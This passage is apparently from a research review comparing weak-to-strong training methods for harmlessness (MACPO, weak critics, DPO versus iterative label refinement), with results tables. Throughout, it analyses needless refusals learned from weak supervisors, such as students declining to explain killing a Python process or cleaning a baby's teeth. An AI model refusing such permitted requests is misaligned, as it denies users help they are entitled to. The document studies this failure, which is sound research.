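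The weak models therefore supply demonstrations and never compare two responses. A response counts as better or worse depending on which model wrote it, much as *RLCD* ranks responses by their prompts. This avoids the errors of a weak judge, but the student chooses between demonstrations by how predictable they are, which is a questionable criterion. A stock apology is very predictable, so if one of the three models refuses a safe request, the student may select that refusal over two good answers.

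A separate reward model scored the students' written responses on both harmlessness datasets. Higher scores are better.

| Training | HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the weak models' responses | 58.5 | 51.4 |
| RLAIF | 56.4 | 59.2 |
| MACPO, first round | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| MACPO, second round | 69.6 | 63.4 |
| MACPO, third round | 70.3 | 63.5 |

The first two rows come close to comparing imitation and judgment directly, since the RLAIF baseline apparently used the weak models to rate responses. Neither signal was consistently better. Imitation did slightly better on one dataset, and RLAIF did clearly better on the other.

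MACPO beat both. On the HH-RLHF harmlessness prompts, human evaluators preferred its responses in 69% of comparisons with a student trained by a variant of imitation, and preferred the other student's in 14%. However, the largest gain on that dataset came in the second round, after the weak models had learned from the student. By the end, the weak models scored higher than the best students trained by the other methods. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the student and weak models learning from each other, rather than from the weak models' initial knowledge. When Lyu and colleagues froze the weak models after the initial stage, the student did worse. With only one weak model, the student's scores began to fall after the second round.

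Scores also dropped substantially when the weak models, rather than the student's negatively trained copy, wrote the rejected responses. A student probably learns more from avoiding mistakes it might make itself. For refusals, this is encouraging only if the copy's mistakes include needless refusals. In harmlessness data, people usually reject a response because it is harmful, so the copy probably gives harmful help more often than it refuses safe requests. OpenAI's student that refused every safe request had learned from data with a similar gap.

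### Asking for advice instead of a verdict

A weak model might notice that something is wrong with a response without knowing how to fix it. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, build a training method on this idea. The strong model, or student, answers a question, the weak model comments on the answer, and the student uses the comment to revise it. The researchers keep a comment only if the revised answer is correct and a second check finds the comment relevant and useful. The student then learns to behave without the comment as it would with it, by minimizing the reverse KL divergence between its probabilities without and with the comment for each token of its original answer.

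A weak model can give a useful critique without solving the problem or choosing between answers, as long as it doesn't point the student in the wrong direction. Many comments on a mathematics problem meet that condition, such as "check the boundary case", which can help even if the critic can't find the answer. A decision about refusal leaves less room for such comments. A critic that recommends a safer response to a question about killing a Python process has effectively given a wrong verdict. It could still give neutral advice, such as to consider what the user probably wants, and the student could apply its own better knowledge.

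In *Constitutional AI*, even inaccurate critiques helped, but the prompts were designed to elicit harm, so advice to be less harmful was nearly always right. If some requests were safe and others dangerous, the critic would first have to tell them apart.

Jin and colleagues tested the method on science questions and on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions whose requirements a program can check, such as length or format. The results therefore extend beyond reasoning, but IFEval, which they use as their "alignment" benchmark, doesn't measure harmlessness or refusal.

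| Test | Before training | Best result during training | Last result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.6% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| Science questions | 38.2% | 42.7% | 39.3% |

The science gain had mostly disappeared by the end of training, and that test had only 121 questions. The researchers also used the test scores to choose the best results, which favours the method.

It is unclear how much the critic's advice contributed. In an earlier experiment without training, the strong model got at least one of 16 attempts right on 77.8% of IFEval prompts when it worked alone, and on 90.8% when it revised its answers after critiques from the weak model. The researchers then repeated the revisions with the worst available critiques, choosing ones that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one where they could find any. The result was still 88.0%. Most of the gain may have come from having a second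 attempt, but the researchers didn't test how well the model did when it revised its answers without a critique.

The filter would be the main obstacle to using this method for refusals. Just as checking a mathematical answer requires a solution, checking a revised refusal requires knowing whether the student should have refused. People who know that can train the student on it directly. If the weak model does the checking instead, the filter reintroduces that model's blind spots.

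### Demonstrations first, judgments second

Developers usually combine the two signals by running SFT first and preference optimization second. In principle, SFT can introduce kinds of responses, such as partial help, that would otherwise be too rare for optimization to reward. Optimizing against the weak model's judgments can then make the student choose good responses more often than its demonstrator did. In one example from Afzali and colleagues, a student declined after SFT to explain how to clean a baby's teeth, but gave a sensible answer after confidence-weighted DPO.

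This works less well when both signals come from the same weak model. If the model writes needless refusals, it will probably also prefer them as a judge, so the second stage will reinforce the first stage's mistake.

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested imitation followed by preference optimization, using a small model to supervise both stages. One copy, trained on correct demonstrations, wrote responses for the student to imitate. Another copy, trained to tell correct responses from worse ones, judged pairs of the student's responses during several rounds of DPO. The tasks were mathematics, database queries and SaferPaca, which mixes ordinary instructions with unsafe ones that the model should refuse.

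After SFT, the students outperformed the small model on every task but remained far below their strong ceilings. DPO then improved them little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. On the mathematics task, DPO did improve the student when the researchers replaced the weak judge with one that always picked the better answer. The weak judge's errors were therefore a large part of the problem.

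They trace the failure to the KL penalty, $\beta$. Suppose, for example, that after SFT the student answers one safe request well only 20% of the time and refuses otherwise, while it answers a second safe request 80% of the time. The judge correctly favours answering the first request 70% of the time, but wrongly favours refusing the second 70% of the time.

| Penalty | Good answers to the first request | Good answers to the second request |
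|---|---|---|
| After SFT only | 20% | 80% |
| DPO, β = 1 | 37% | 63% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 99.9% | under 0.1% |

A strong penalty leaves most of the first mistake in place, while a weak one corrects it but ruins the second response. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt found the same tradeoff in their mathematics experiments. With unreliable verdicts, DPO improved the student only within a narrow range of strong penalties, and these were too restrictive to undo what the student had learned from bad demonstrations.

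Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the weak judge to edit the demonstrations. The student writes a new response for each one, which replaces the original if the judge prefers it. The researchers then train a new student on the edited data with SFT and repeat the process. A wrong verdict now spoils one demonstration, and the student is no longer trained to keep raising a score. This method did better than DPO on mathematics, coding and SaferPaca. It also did better on a set of general instructions, where human workers wrote and compared responses under time pressure.

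SaferPaca makes this one of the few tests that include refusals and use a weak model as both writer and judge. But the score is how often GPT-4o prefers the student's response to a reference answer, averaged over ordinary and unsafe instructions, so it doesn't show which kind of instruction the student improved on. A judge that systematically prefers refusals would also replace good answers with refusals, so editing the data does not solve the blind-spot problem.

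DPO's failure in that study may also depend on whose responses the weak judge compared. Afzali and colleagues mostly used pairs from existing datasets, but in one experiment a 3-billion-parameter student wrote new responses throughout training. When the weak judge chose between them, the final student beat its SFT version on only 55.1% of prompts from the combined HH-RLHF data, compared with 85.3% when a dedicated reward model chose. Both models had about half a billion parameters, so size can't explain the difference.

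In the main experiments, the same student had reached 73.3% with weighted labels on existing pairs. (A later table gives 61.3%, apparently copied from the results for another model.) The researchers suggest that the judge failed because it had learned only from responses in the dataset, and the student's new responses looked different. The main argument for supervising a student with judgments is that it can write better responses than its judge can, but a weak judge is least prepared to assess those responses. Afzali and colleagues propose updating the judge as the student changes, which would require reliable labels for the student's new responses.
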